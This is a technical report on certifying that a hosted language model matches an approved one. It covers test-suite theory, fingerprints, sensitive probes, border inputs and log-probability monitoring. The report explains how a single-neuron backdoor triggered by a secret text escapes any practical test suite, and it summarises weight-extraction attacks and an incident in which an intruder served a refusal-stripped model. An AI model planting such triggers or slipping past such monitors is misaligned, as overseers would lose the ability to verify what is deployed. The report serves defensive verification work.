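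The W-method's logic still applies to language models. Any guarantee depends on a fault domain, and a probe is useful if it separates the approved model from a specific alternative, just as each sequence in W separates states. If the fault domain is five other models, and each answers at least one prompt differently from the approved model, five probes are enough to rule them all out.

### The fewest probes that single out one function

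Learning theorists study the same problem in terms of teaching, where a teacher who knows a function wants to give a student the fewest examples that rule out every other candidate. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) uses definitions from Goldman and Kearns (1995). A teaching set for a function g in a class G is a set of inputs, with g's outputs, that no other function in G fits. The teaching dimension of G is the size of the smallest teaching set for the function in G that needs the most examples. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) uses "specifying set" to mean much the same as "teaching set".

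If G consists of the approved model and every other model in the fault domain, a teaching set for the approved model is a complete test suite. The certifier needs to know the size of that set, which can be much smaller than the teaching dimension of the whole class.

Polynomials are an easy case, because any d + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree d. Two different cubics agree at no more than three points, since their difference has at most three roots, so four probes prove that a served cubic is the approved one. If the certifier instead uses a single probe, picked at random from the whole numbers from 1 to a million, a wrong cubic passes with a probability of no more than 3 in a million.

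The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables. Suppose two different polynomials have degree at most d, and the certifier draws each variable's value independently at random from a set of N numbers. The polynomials then agree at that point with probability at most d/N. With 1,000 variables, degree 10 and N equal to a million, a single probe has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing the difference. Proving a match with certainty would take about 3 × 10²³ probes, one for each possible coefficient. Near-certainty takes far fewer probes than proof here because two different polynomials disagree almost everywhere.

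The other extreme is a class that contains the approved function and every function that differs from it at exactly one input. With a million possible inputs, a complete suite has to include all of them, and a single random probe has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing a given change.

*Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) discusses the class made up of the empty set and all one-element sets. One example is enough to teach a one-element set, because the student only has to see the element. Teaching the empty set requires showing that every possible element is absent. Moore's combination locks have the same structure. One probe proves that a keypad from that family opens for the code 1234, but proving that a keypad never opens requires trying all 10,000 codes, and a certifier who wants to rule out hidden behaviour faces this second kind of task.

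These classes are simple by a standard measure of complexity, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which a class's functions can produce every pattern of yes and no. The class containing the empty set and the one-element sets has VC dimension 1, and a learner can approximate any set in it from a few random examples. *Teaching and compressing* also reports an infinite class with VC dimension 1 in which no function has a finite teaching set.

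Suppose a thermostat is on at or above some temperature t, which can be any real number. However many temperatures the tester tries, there is a gap between t and the highest one tried below it, and another thermostat with its threshold in that gap would pass every test. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) defines the teaching dimension as infinite in such cases.

### Where neural networks fall

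Neural networks can resemble any of these classes, depending on what the certifier includes in the fault domain and which outputs the service returns. The basic unit of many networks is the ReLU neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one input x, it computes max(0, wx + b). If a service returns the exact output of such a neuron, two probes with positive outputs determine w and b, since two points fix a line. If the service returns only whether the output is positive, the neuron behaves like a thermostat, and no finite number of probes is enough. Real computers store weights with limited precision, so the number is finite but can be very large.

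A single extra neuron is enough to produce the one-point change. A network can receive a text of K tokens as a set of inputs, one for each possible token at each position. Each input is 1 if its token is there and 0 if it isn't. Someone can then choose a secret text and connect its K inputs to a new neuron, with weights of 1 and a bias of −(K − 1). The neuron outputs 1 if all K tokens match, and 0 if any token is wrong, because the total is then at most 0. If the neuron has a large weight to the score of some token, the network answers the secret text with that token and behaves normally otherwise.

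A fault domain that allows one extra neuron of this kind therefore includes a hidden change for every text, so a complete suite has to try every text. For K = 20 there are about 10¹⁰² texts. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the lock would need a little more machinery to gather the tokens from their positions, but it would work on the same principle.

Ordinary changes such as quantization and fine-tuning are more like the polynomial case. They shift a model's scores on many kinds of prompt, so random probes can find them. But no equivalent of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma sets a minimum on how often two different networks disagree, and the one-neuron lock shows that no such minimum can exist unless the fault domain is restricted.

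### Recovering a network from its answers

The closest thing to a complete test suite for neural networks comes from research on stealing models by querying them. If the answers to a finite set of queries determine every weight, they also determine the network's output on every other input.

The attacks exploit the shape of the function that a ReLU network computes. The function is linear except where a neuron switches on or off, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease belongs to a neuron. In outline, an attacker does the following:

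1. Move along a straight line through the space of inputs and measure the slope of the output. Where the slope changes, the line has crossed a crease.
2. At the crease, nudge each input in turn and measure how sharply the output bends. The bend is proportional to the size of the neuron's weight for that input, so weights of 3 and −6 give bends in the ratio 1 to 2.
3. Nudge two inputs together to compare their signs. For weights of 3 and −6 the bend is 3 units, whereas weights of 3 and 6 would give 9.
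4. Work out on which side of the crease the neuron is active.
5. After recovering the whole layer, calculate its outputs and repeat the process for the next layer.

Rolnick and Körding proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) that queries can reveal the layers, weights and biases of almost any fully connected ReLU network (one where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer), provided that the creases of connected neurons cross. Queries can't reveal the order of the neurons within a layer or a scaling factor for each neuron, but neither affects the output. In experiments, the method recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

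*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treated recovering a network's parameters as code-breaking and greatly reduced the number of queries needed. Its method recovered a 100,480-parameter network for reading handwritten digits in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter. On a 420-parameter network it used about 140,000 queries, while Rolnick and Körding's method used 33 million and failed in all ten attempts.

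The weights of deeper networks were harder to recover. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating the Deep* that earlier attacks had rarely got past the third hidden layer. A 2024 attack on a network with 1.2 million parameters recovered only the signs of the weights, with their sizes already given. Liu and colleagues recovered most of a network with eight hidden layers using queries alone, but each layer had just eight neurons and the attack took more than 900 million queries.

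Even then, the copy was accurate to within 0.04% on only about 73% of the input space. Elsewhere, the answer could depend on a weight that the attack had missed. Extra queries do not always fix this. In a separate test on another eight-layer network, Liu and colleagues attacked each layer with the previous ones already known. Doubling the number of crease points raised the covered share only from 74.1% to 74.8%. Some weights affected the output but had no effect at any crease the attack could use.

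These attacks also required the attacker to know the number and width of the layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The attacker guesses a layer's width, runs part of the attack, and checks the results for patterns that appear only when the guess is right or too high.

| Attack | Network: inputs, hidden layers, outputs | Parameters | Queries | Result |
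|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 784, one layer of 128, 1 | 100,480 | 3 million | largest error about 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Liu and colleagues | 3,072, eight layers of 8, 10 | about 25,000 | 930 million | accurate on about 73% of the input space |
| Shen and colleagues | 784, two layers of 64, 10 | about 55,000 | 8 to 14 million | layers and weights all recovered |

### Why the attacks don't give a suite for language models

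To use Carlini and colleagues' attack, an attacker must be able to send any real-valued input and receive the network's raw outputs, calculated in 64-bit arithmetic. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) studied lower precision in *Beyond Scalar Probes*. They recovered parameters more accurately when they combined all of a network's outputs instead of using only one, especially in 32-bit arithmetic. Two further refinements required extra queries and could make the results worse at lower precision. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that a provider can defeat their method by adding noise to the outputs, and the log probabilities from commercial services already fluctuate even when no one is trying to hide anything.

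Some attacks use only the network's top answer, which is closer to what a certifier gets from a text-only service. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that a single neuron that is almost always active can block such an attack. The attacker has to find inputs that switch the neuron off, which gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They propose a workaround, and *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports recovering all the signs in polynomial time from top answers alone, but both papers deal with ReLU networks.

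With a language model, the attacker can't take the small steps that the method relies on, because no token lies a millionth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Llama models also use a smooth function in place of ReLU, so their graphs have no creases. Shen and colleagues cite 2026 papers on other activation functions and on convolutional networks, which process images, so the restriction to plain ReLU networks is loosening. But at 30 queries per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would still take 2.1 trillion queries, or 67 years at a thousand per second. Liu and colleagues needed about 37,000 queries per parameter for their deep network.

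Unlike a thief, a certifier already has the approved weights, so they can calculate where the creases should be and check for them there instead of searching. This would confirm that the expected neurons are present, but not that there are no others. In a ReLU network, a lock like the one above adds a crease around one small region of the input space, and a search along a limited number of lines would almost certainly miss it.

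### Extracted automata and probabilistic machines

Another approach is to build a finite-state machine that imitates the network and derive the tests from that machine. Recurrent networks suit this approach because they process one symbol at a time and carry a fixed-length list of numbers from each step to the next, which acts as their state. A learning algorithm sends chosen sequences to the network and builds a small machine that matches all the outputs so far. It then looks for a sequence on which the two differ, and uses any it finds to correct the machine. The algorithm might extract a two-state machine from a network trained to recognise strings with an even number of 1s.

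The weak point is the search for a difference between the automaton and the network. As Kruger and colleagues explain, the theory assumes that someone can say whether the automaton and the black box are equivalent, which is impossible in practice. Dana Angluin pioneered one substitute, which is to test random sequences. If the automaton and the network agree on all of them, the automaton is probably right about most sequences drawn in the same way, but the network could still behave differently on sequences longer than any in the sample.

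This matters if a certifier then generates a W-method suite from the automaton, because the suite can prove at most that the served network matches the automaton. If the approved network differs from the automaton on some long string, a served network that matches the automaton will pass every test and still differ from the approved network on that string.

The original W-method also requires one fixed output for each input, which a model doesn't give when its answers are sampled randomly. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* extends the method to machines with non-deterministic or weighted transitions, and reduces the number of tests by combining states. One example is a machine that accepts a string of a's and b's if the third symbol from the end is an a. A deterministic machine needs eight states to keep track of the last three symbols. A non-deterministic machine needs only four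 because it can follow several possibilities at once.

The state cover for the non-deterministic machine also has four sequences instead of eight, because the tester can treat a combination of states as covered once the sequences reach its parts. The whole suite has 24 tests. The saving grows quickly. If the rule concerns the eleventh symbol from the end, the non-deterministic machine has 12 states and the deterministic one has 2,048.

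The same framework covers probabilistic automata, which seem to be what a certifier needs for a model running above temperature zero, but the suite compares exact output distributions, and the paper acknowledges that testers can usually only approximate these by sampling. The same reduction in tests would also require the model's behaviour after most texts to be an exact combination of its behaviour after a few others, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

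Nobody appears to have published a complete test suite for a language model. A search of papers from 2025 onwards found complete suites only for finite-state machines and related models, but the search was too narrow to rule out an exception. Anyone building a complete suite for even a small language model would first have to justify a fault domain that excludes the one-neuron lock.

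## Choosing probes that a changed model will answer differently

Without a complete suite, the certifier has to decide which changes are likely and pick probes that those changes would affect. An incident in November 2026 shows why the choice matters. Prime Intellect, a company that sells access to hosted models, was serving DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash when an intruder replaced a copy of the model with a publicly available "abliterated" version, meaning one modified to stop it refusing harmful requests. The replacement answered customers for 53 hours between 8 and 10 November, according to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*.

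The intruder left the chat template, tokenizer and serving configuration alone. Prime Intellect tested the modified weights and found that refusals had almost disappeared, but it found no effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, or on τ-bench, where a model uses software tools to help simulated customers.

| Set of harmful prompts | Prompts | Original model refused | Replacement refused |
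|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

A certifier who compared scores on the science questions would have passed the replacement, however many questions they asked. On these figures, flagging the service if it complied with one randomly chosen JailbreakBench prompt would have caught the replacement 99% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Using two prompts and flagging the service only if it complied with both would still have caught the replacement 98% of the time, and would have cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 5,000. These detection rates assume that the probes reach the replaced copy, since other copies behind the same address may have been untouched.

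The right probes depend on the purpose. Much of the research on identifying models looks for probes that still identify a model after someone has altered it. A certifier wants nearly the opposite, probes that an altered model will answer differently.

### Fingerprints that survive changes

A fingerprint is a set of prompts whose answers identify a model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes one built for security testers who want to know which model is behind a chatbot, so that they can choose attacks that work on it. The tool sends as few as eight questions and passes the answers to a trained classifier, which picked the right model version out of 42 more than 95% of the time.

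A good LLMmap question draws very different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt, temperature or surrounding software. In symbols, d(M_v(q), M_v′(q)) should be large on average and d(s(M_v(q)), s′(M_v(q))) small, where M_v(q) is version v's answer to question q, s and s′ are two ways of setting up a model, and d measures the difference between two answers. Questions about the model's own training, such as its data cutoff date, work well even when the answers are made up, because they tend to differ between versions. Asking for the model's name is unreliable, since Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, answered that it was GPT-4.

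This stability makes LLMmap unsuitable for much of a certifier's work. A question that gets the same answer under every system prompt cannot reveal a change to the system prompt, such as the one made to Grok's. LLMmap can distinguish closely related models, such as two versions of Phi-3-medium that differ in context length, when it already has records of both. It did worse when *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to find the parent models of 22 suspect models, ranking the correct parent first for five and in the top three for 11.

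Companies that publish or license models want fingerprints for a different reason, to prove that someone else's product is built on theirs. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes Instructional Fingerprinting, in which the owner trains the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, then sends that prompt to a suspect service. The method succeeds if the secret response survives any fine-tuning or compression by whoever took the model. If the original DeepSeek model had carried such a fingerprint, the abliterated copy might well have passed as genuine.

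*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a model's owner to find out whether a third-party app is using the model. The method starts with a request for a random number and adds a string of odd-looking tokens. A search algorithm with access to the model's weights adjusts the string until the model gives a chosen answer, such as 314, while other models still answer more or less at random. A single query identified the target model over 95% of the time, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. The prompt also keeps working after minor changes to the model, which helps an owner looking for a leaked copy but means that, for a certifier, the expected answer shows only that the service is running something close to the approved model.

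Gubri and colleagues also tried asking for random digits without the added string, but rejected the idea because the answer depended on the system prompt. When asked for a random string of four digits, Llama-2-13B-chat always wrote 4529 under its default system prompt, 8273 under a marketing prompt and 2341 under a Shakespearean one. Such an answer can't identify a model across different apps, but it gives certifiers a very easy way to notice that someone has changed a system prompt.

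### Probes that break under any change

*VerIDeep* (2018) addressed a problem much closer to the certifier's. A customer uploads a neural network to a cloud company and wants to check that the company is serving it unaltered. The customer uses a local copy of the correct model to transform inputs into "sensitive samples", whose outputs depend strongly on the model's weights, and records those outputs. The customer then sends the samples to the cloud and compares the results. A slightly altered model is much more likely to give a different output for these samples than for ordinary inputs.

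Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, adapted this idea to language models. They define a prompt's sensitivity as the size of the derivative of the model's output with respect to its weights, which is roughly how much the output changes when the weights change slightly. Maximising this directly is slow for a model with billions of weights, so they use a shortcut based on the model's last step, which multiplies a table of weights, W, by a list of numbers, r, to get a score for every token. If somebody changes W by a small amount D, the scores change by D·r, so prompts that produce a larger r tend to react more strongly. They therefore search for prompts that make r as large as possible, and argue that sensitivity to changes in the other layers rises with it.

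To allow for random sampling, they record the 50 most likely first tokens for each probe and flag the service if it returns any other token. They tested the method on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which they altered by fine-tuning, planting backdoors and quantization. A single probe caught between 43.4% and 100% of the altered models, depending on the model and the change, and caught the smallest share of models altered by 8-bit quantization. Five probes caught at least 99.2% in every case.

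Bai and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, which shifts many weights at once, so these probes detected them without containing the trigger. Sensitive probes would not react to a one-neuron lock added by hand.

Choosing probes that differ from each other also helps. Against a backdoor trained into the last three layers of one model, two randomly chosen probes had a detection rate of 61.6%, compared with 88.2% for two probes chosen to be far apart in the model's internal representation.

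The 50-token rule gave no false alarms as long as the service sampled from at most 50 tokens. When the researchers let an unaltered model sample from 100 tokens, testing with one probe gave a false alarm 11.2% of the time. They report 2.8% for five probes, which is hard to explain, because the service fails the test if any one probe fails, so adding probes shouldn't lower the rate.

*RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test meant to distinguish harmless changes in sampling from altered weights. Changing the temperature raises every probability to the same power and then rescales them to add up to 100%. Suppose the approved model answers a probe with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Halving the temperature makes these 78%, 20% and 2%, but no temperature can make "No" more common than "Sure". The test flags the service if its answers fit none of the distributions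 that a change of temperature could produce, or if a token from outside the recorded list appears too early. With five probes, its accuracy in detecting very lightly fine-tuned models reached 98.8%. A certifier who approved a particular temperature would still want to know if it changed, but would treat that as a different kind of problem from altered weights.

Both methods need the approved model's weights to make the probes, so a certifier with access only to a live service has to find sensitive prompts another way.

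### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using only the text of the answers. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the model's most likely next token. At a temperature near 0, the service sometimes returns one of the tied tokens and sometimes another. A very small change to the weights breaks the tie, and the service then returns the same token every time.

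Their theory measures how visible a small change is to someone who sees only sampled tokens. Suppose somebody gradually alters the weights, and let u_i be the rate at which token i's score moves as they do so. At temperature T, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of one sampled token is given by

SNR² = (1/T²) · Σ_i p_i (u_i − ū)²

where p_i is the probability of token i at that temperature and ū = Σ_i p_i u_i is the average rate. The paper writes this with matrices, but it is the variance of u_i, weighted by how likely each token is, divided by T². Only differences between tokens matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities as they were. The number of samples that a test needs is proportional to 1/SNR², so doubling the SNR cuts the samples to a quarter.

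Lowering the temperature has two opposite effects. Dividing by a smaller T² increases the SNR, but the probability also concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens, which can shrink the variance. The paper's main theorem shows which effect wins as T approaches 0:

- If one token has the highest score, the SNR falls to 0. When the next score is lower by a gap Δ, the probabilities of the other tokens shrink at least as fast as exp(−Δ/T), which outweighs the growth of 1/T².
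- If two or more tokens tie for the highest score, they stay equally likely at every temperature. The variance then settles at a fixed value while 1/T² keeps growing, so the SNR grows without limit. The only exceptions are changes that move all the tied scores by exactly the same amount, and almost no changes do.

The table shows SNR² for a vocabulary of two tokens whose rates u_i differ by 1.

| Temperature | Scores tied | Scores 1 apart |
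|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.0045 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

At temperature 1, the certifier's choice of prompt hardly matters. At temperature 0.01, the tied prompt is extremely sensitive to changes in the model, while the other prompt is useless for detecting them.

Exact ties between token scores happen mostly because computers round the scores. In BF16, scores between 16 and 32 must be multiples of 0.125, so the two leading tokens can easily get the same score, as they often did in Du and colleagues' comparison of number formats. Nearly tied tokens can also swap places from one request to the next.

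At temperature 0, a server with fully repeatable arithmetic would presumably break each tie the same way every time, so a search for inputs with varying answers would find none. But the certifier would not need border inputs in that case, because the answers should match token for token.

### Finding and using border inputs

The resulting method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking or B3IT, works as follows:

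1. Send a large number of very short prompts to the service at temperature 0, three times each.
2. Keep the prompts that return more than one different first token.
3. Send each of these another 50 times and record which tokens appear.
4. To check the service later, send the same prompts a few more times and compare the tokens with the record.

If a prompt has two equally likely outputs, sending it three times produces both 75% of the time. If one prompt in a hundred is such a border input, finding each one takes about 400 requests.

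Suppose a prompt has two tied tokens, "red" and "blue", each with a 50% chance. After 50 reference samples, the certifier has almost certainly seen both. The simplest rule is to flag the service if the new samples contain only one of the two tokens, or any other token. With three new samples, an unchanged model returns the same token every time with probability 2 × (1/2)³, so the false-alarm rate is 25%. With six, the rate is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

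If the changed model always answers "red", this rule detects the change with either three or six samples. It is less reliable if the changed model answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. The rule then detects the change 73% of the time with three samples but only 53% of the time with six, because six samples are more likely to include a "blue".

If the certifier has five such prompts, samples each three times, and flags the service when any one prompt gives the same token all three times, the false-alarm rate is 76%. Requiring all five to do so lowers the rate to 0.1%, but misses any change that leaves one of the ties in place. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead calculated the total variation distance between the new and reference samples for each prompt, then averaged the five distances.

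They evaluated B3IT on TinyChange, a benchmark that Chauvin and colleagues created for their earlier work on log probabilities. TinyChange alters a model in graded amounts by fine-tuning it on one or more examples, deleting a fraction of its weights, or adding random noise. They report the results as AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher reading for a changed model than for an unchanged one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

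Across nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, assuming hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing, Gao and colleagues' method, reached only 0.61 at that cost when run at temperature 0, and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the only change to the model was a single fine-tuning step on one example. Sampling five prompts ten times each also worked better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

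The researchers searched 131 live endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. The trial counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so it would not have reported a 53-hour replacement like the one at Prime Intellect. A certifier worried about intruders needs a rule that flags changes sooner, and will have to accept more false alarms.

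B3IT also cannot detect that a provider has served the wrong model from the first day, because it compares a service only with its own past. This matters more to a certifier than to an ordinary customer. Finding border inputs on a trusted copy of the approved model and looking for the same ties at the service may not work well, because ties depend on hardware and software as well as weights. When two providers offered the same model, a border input at one had only 2.4 times the odds of being a border input at the other, compared with other prompts. For different models the ratio was 1.07, or almost no relationship. The certifier should therefore record the reference samples from the provider's own service at the time of approval, when there is other evidence of which model is loaded.

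### Log probability tracking

If a service returns log probabilities, the choice of prompt hardly matters. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in return, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. To compare a service at two different times, their method does the following:

1. Send the prompt ten times on each occasion.
2. Average each token's log probability over the ten responses. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response, since the true value cannot be higher.
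3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Use a permutation test to see whether a gap of this size could be due to chance.

Among the 16 prompts tested, the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about one percentage point over the shortest. Log probabilities show a shift in the scores directly, whereas a text-only test can detect the shift only once it is large enough to change the sampled tokens. Border inputs can compensate for this disadvantage.

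The table gives the average results for 290 altered versions of five models in TinyChange. The costs again assume hourly testing at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Prompts | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | the letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on a standard exam | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

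The confidence intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clear advantage of log probability tracking is its lower cost. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the full set of weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

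Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, where customers might expect more stability. No provider confirmed any change. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In one case the numbers stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which probably reflects a superficial edit to the tokenizer. The method can't tell a new model from new hardware or software.

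The test's main limitation is that only 23% of endpoints returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. Log probabilities are worth asking for if the certifier can set conditions, because they allow a far more sensitive test than the same number of text answers would, and supplying them would put little burden on the provider.

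### Probes for the properties the auditor examined

An alarm from a sensitive probe means something has changed, but the change may only be in the processors or the serving software. Nebius told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly. A certifier who treated every alarm as a violation would spend a lot of time investigating routine maintenance.

Sensitive probes can also miss important changes. Suppose the provider removes a filter that blocks requests for help with making weapons, or starts sending medical questions to a cheaper model. The response to the probe "x" stays the same, because it neither triggers the filter nor goes to the cheaper model. Only probes about weapons or medicine can reveal these changes.

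For this reason the certifier also needs probes for the properties the audit covered. A sensible way to choose them is to obtain a copy of the approved model that lacks one of these properties, send a large pool of prompts to both models, and keep the prompts that best distinguish the two, much as a characterisation set distinguishes states. To test for lost refusals, the altered copy could be an abliterated version like the one at Prime Intellect. The original DeepSeek model already failed to refuse 42 of the 240 HarmBench prompts, so those 42 can't show that refusals have disappeared. The certifier should also include some harmless requests, because a service that refused everything would pass a suite of only harmful ones.

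To choose probes for other properties, the certifier needs different altered copies. If the audit examined political bias, the certifier could write slanted system prompts and look for questions whose answers change. If it examined medical accuracy, a heavily compressed copy would be more useful. These probes reliably detect only changes that resemble the ones the certifier used to choose them. A fine-tuned model that still refused harmful requests but recommended a sponsor's products would pass all the refusal probes, although log probability tracking would probably detect that something had changed.

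A certifier needs both sensitive and targeted probes when approval depends on particular behaviour and the provider may update its systems between audits. Sensitive probes are cheap enough to run every hour. The certifier should run the targeted probes whenever the sensitive ones raise an alarm, and also on a regular schedule, since filters and routing rules can change without setting off an alarm. In the Prime Intellect case, log probability tracking would very likely have detected the modified weights, though nobody has published such a test. A handful of harmful prompts would then have shown how serious the change was.

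One kind of probe can be enough for narrower purposes. A research group that needs reproducible results can treat any change as a failure and use only sensitive probes. A company that would accept any competent model that refuses certain requests needs only targeted probes.

To reduce false alarms from harmless changes, the certifier can run the approved model in every legitimate configuration before choosing the sensitive probes, and record how much the answers vary. The probes need to give similar answers only across the approved processors and software versions, a much narrower requirement than the one Pasquini and colleagues set for LLMmap's questions, which must give similar answers under any system prompt. Many border inputs would probably fail this check, because their ties depend on the hardware. Log probabilities are easier to calibrate, since the certifier can measure the size of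 a shift and compare it with the shifts between legitimate configurations.

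## How many probes are needed

If the provider has replaced the approved model completely, a few probes that a changed model would answer differently may be enough to detect it. A partial replacement, where only some requests go to a different model, is harder to catch because most probes still reach the approved model and return the expected answer.

### The basic count

Suppose a share ρ of requests gets a deviating answer, and the certifier recognises every deviating answer on sight. One probe misses the problem with probability 1 − ρ, so N independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − ρ)^N. To keep this probability down to δ, the certifier needs

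N = ln(δ) / ln(1 − ρ)

probes, rounded up. For a 95% chance of detection, δ is 0.05. That gives 29 probes if 10% of requests deviate, 299 if 1% do, and 2,995 if 0.1% do. For small ρ the count is close to 3/ρ.

In practice, a substitute gives many of the same answers as the approved model, so the certifier recognises a deviation only with some probability d. Each probe then exposes the problem with probability ρd, which replaces ρ in the formula. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) derive almost the same count, ln(1/δ)/(ρd), for gateways that send some requests to a cheaper model.

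| Share of requests that deviate | Probes if d = 1 | Probes if d = 0.5 | Probes if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

These counts also assume that the approved model never gives an answer that looks like a deviation. If it does so 1% of the time, a certifier who sends 299 probes and flags the service at the first suspicious answer will flag a matching service 95% of the time. Keeping the false-alarm rate to 5% over 299 probes requires that no more than about 1 in 6,000 of the approved model's answers look like deviations.

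When the answers are less clear-cut than that, the certifier can require several suspicious ones before flagging the service. On JailbreakBench's harmful prompts, Prime Intellect's original model complied 2% of the time and the intruder's replacement 99%. If the replacement had answered a tenth of all requests, the service would have complied with about 11.7% of probes. Sending 29 probes and flagging any compliance would have given a false-alarm rate of 44%. Sending 64 probes and flagging the service at four or more compliant answers lowers that rate to 4%, with a 95% chance of detection. An error rate of 2% per answer therefore roughly doubles the number of probes needed.

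### Reading a clean run

The same formula also gives an upper limit on the deviation rate when all N probes come back clean. If the rate were above about 3/N, the probes would have revealed at least one deviation with at least 95% probability. Three hundred clean probes therefore put the rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the certifier recognises only half of all deviations, the limit doubles to about 2%.

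On a service that handles a million requests a day, a rate below 1% can still mean nearly 10,000 answers that deviate from the approved model's.

The limit applies only to requests drawn the same way as the probes. Three hundred clean answers to English programming questions, all sent on a Tuesday morning, give no limit for medical questions or for the evening peak. If the provider and the privacy rules allow it, the certifier could draw probes at random from real traffic. The limit would then cover the traffic as a whole, but still not a secret trigger that almost nobody types.

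### Anthropic's faults in 2025

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long texts, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of affected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

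If every misrouted answer had been recognisable, 18 probes would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault during the worst hour, and 373 would have been enough in early August. The same chance would have required 1,663 probes on Amazon's Bedrock, where the error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and at least 750,000 on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, where it stayed below 0.0004%.

The low value of d explains much of the delay. The misrouted requests still went to servers running Claude. Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If an evaluation recognised, say, 2% of misrouted answers, it would have needed 935 probes in the worst hour and about 18,700 in early August.

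Two more bugs arrived on 25 and 26 August. Each of the three produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints looked like random variation. Privacy controls limited the engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. With one of the bugs, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a certifier who tried each prompt once could easily have missed it.

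The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Probes sent in one session therefore can't be assumed to be independent. Eighteen of them might all reach the same healthy server and provide little more evidence than one. The certifier should open a new session for each probe, and preferably use several accounts and locations.

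Another bug was much easier to recognise because it occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A simple program can spot these characters, and a model that is working correctly almost never produces them in such answers. Anthropic has since added a check for them to its deployment process. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

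### Averages and outliers

A benchmark score is an average, and averages hide partial faults. If a share ρ of the answers comes from a substitute whose mean score is lower by Δ, the overall mean falls by only ρΔ. The random error in a mean of N scores is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, the fall has to be about 3.3 times the random error, so the certifier needs

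N ≈ 10.8 · σ² / (ρΔ)²

scores, even if the approved model's mean is known exactly.

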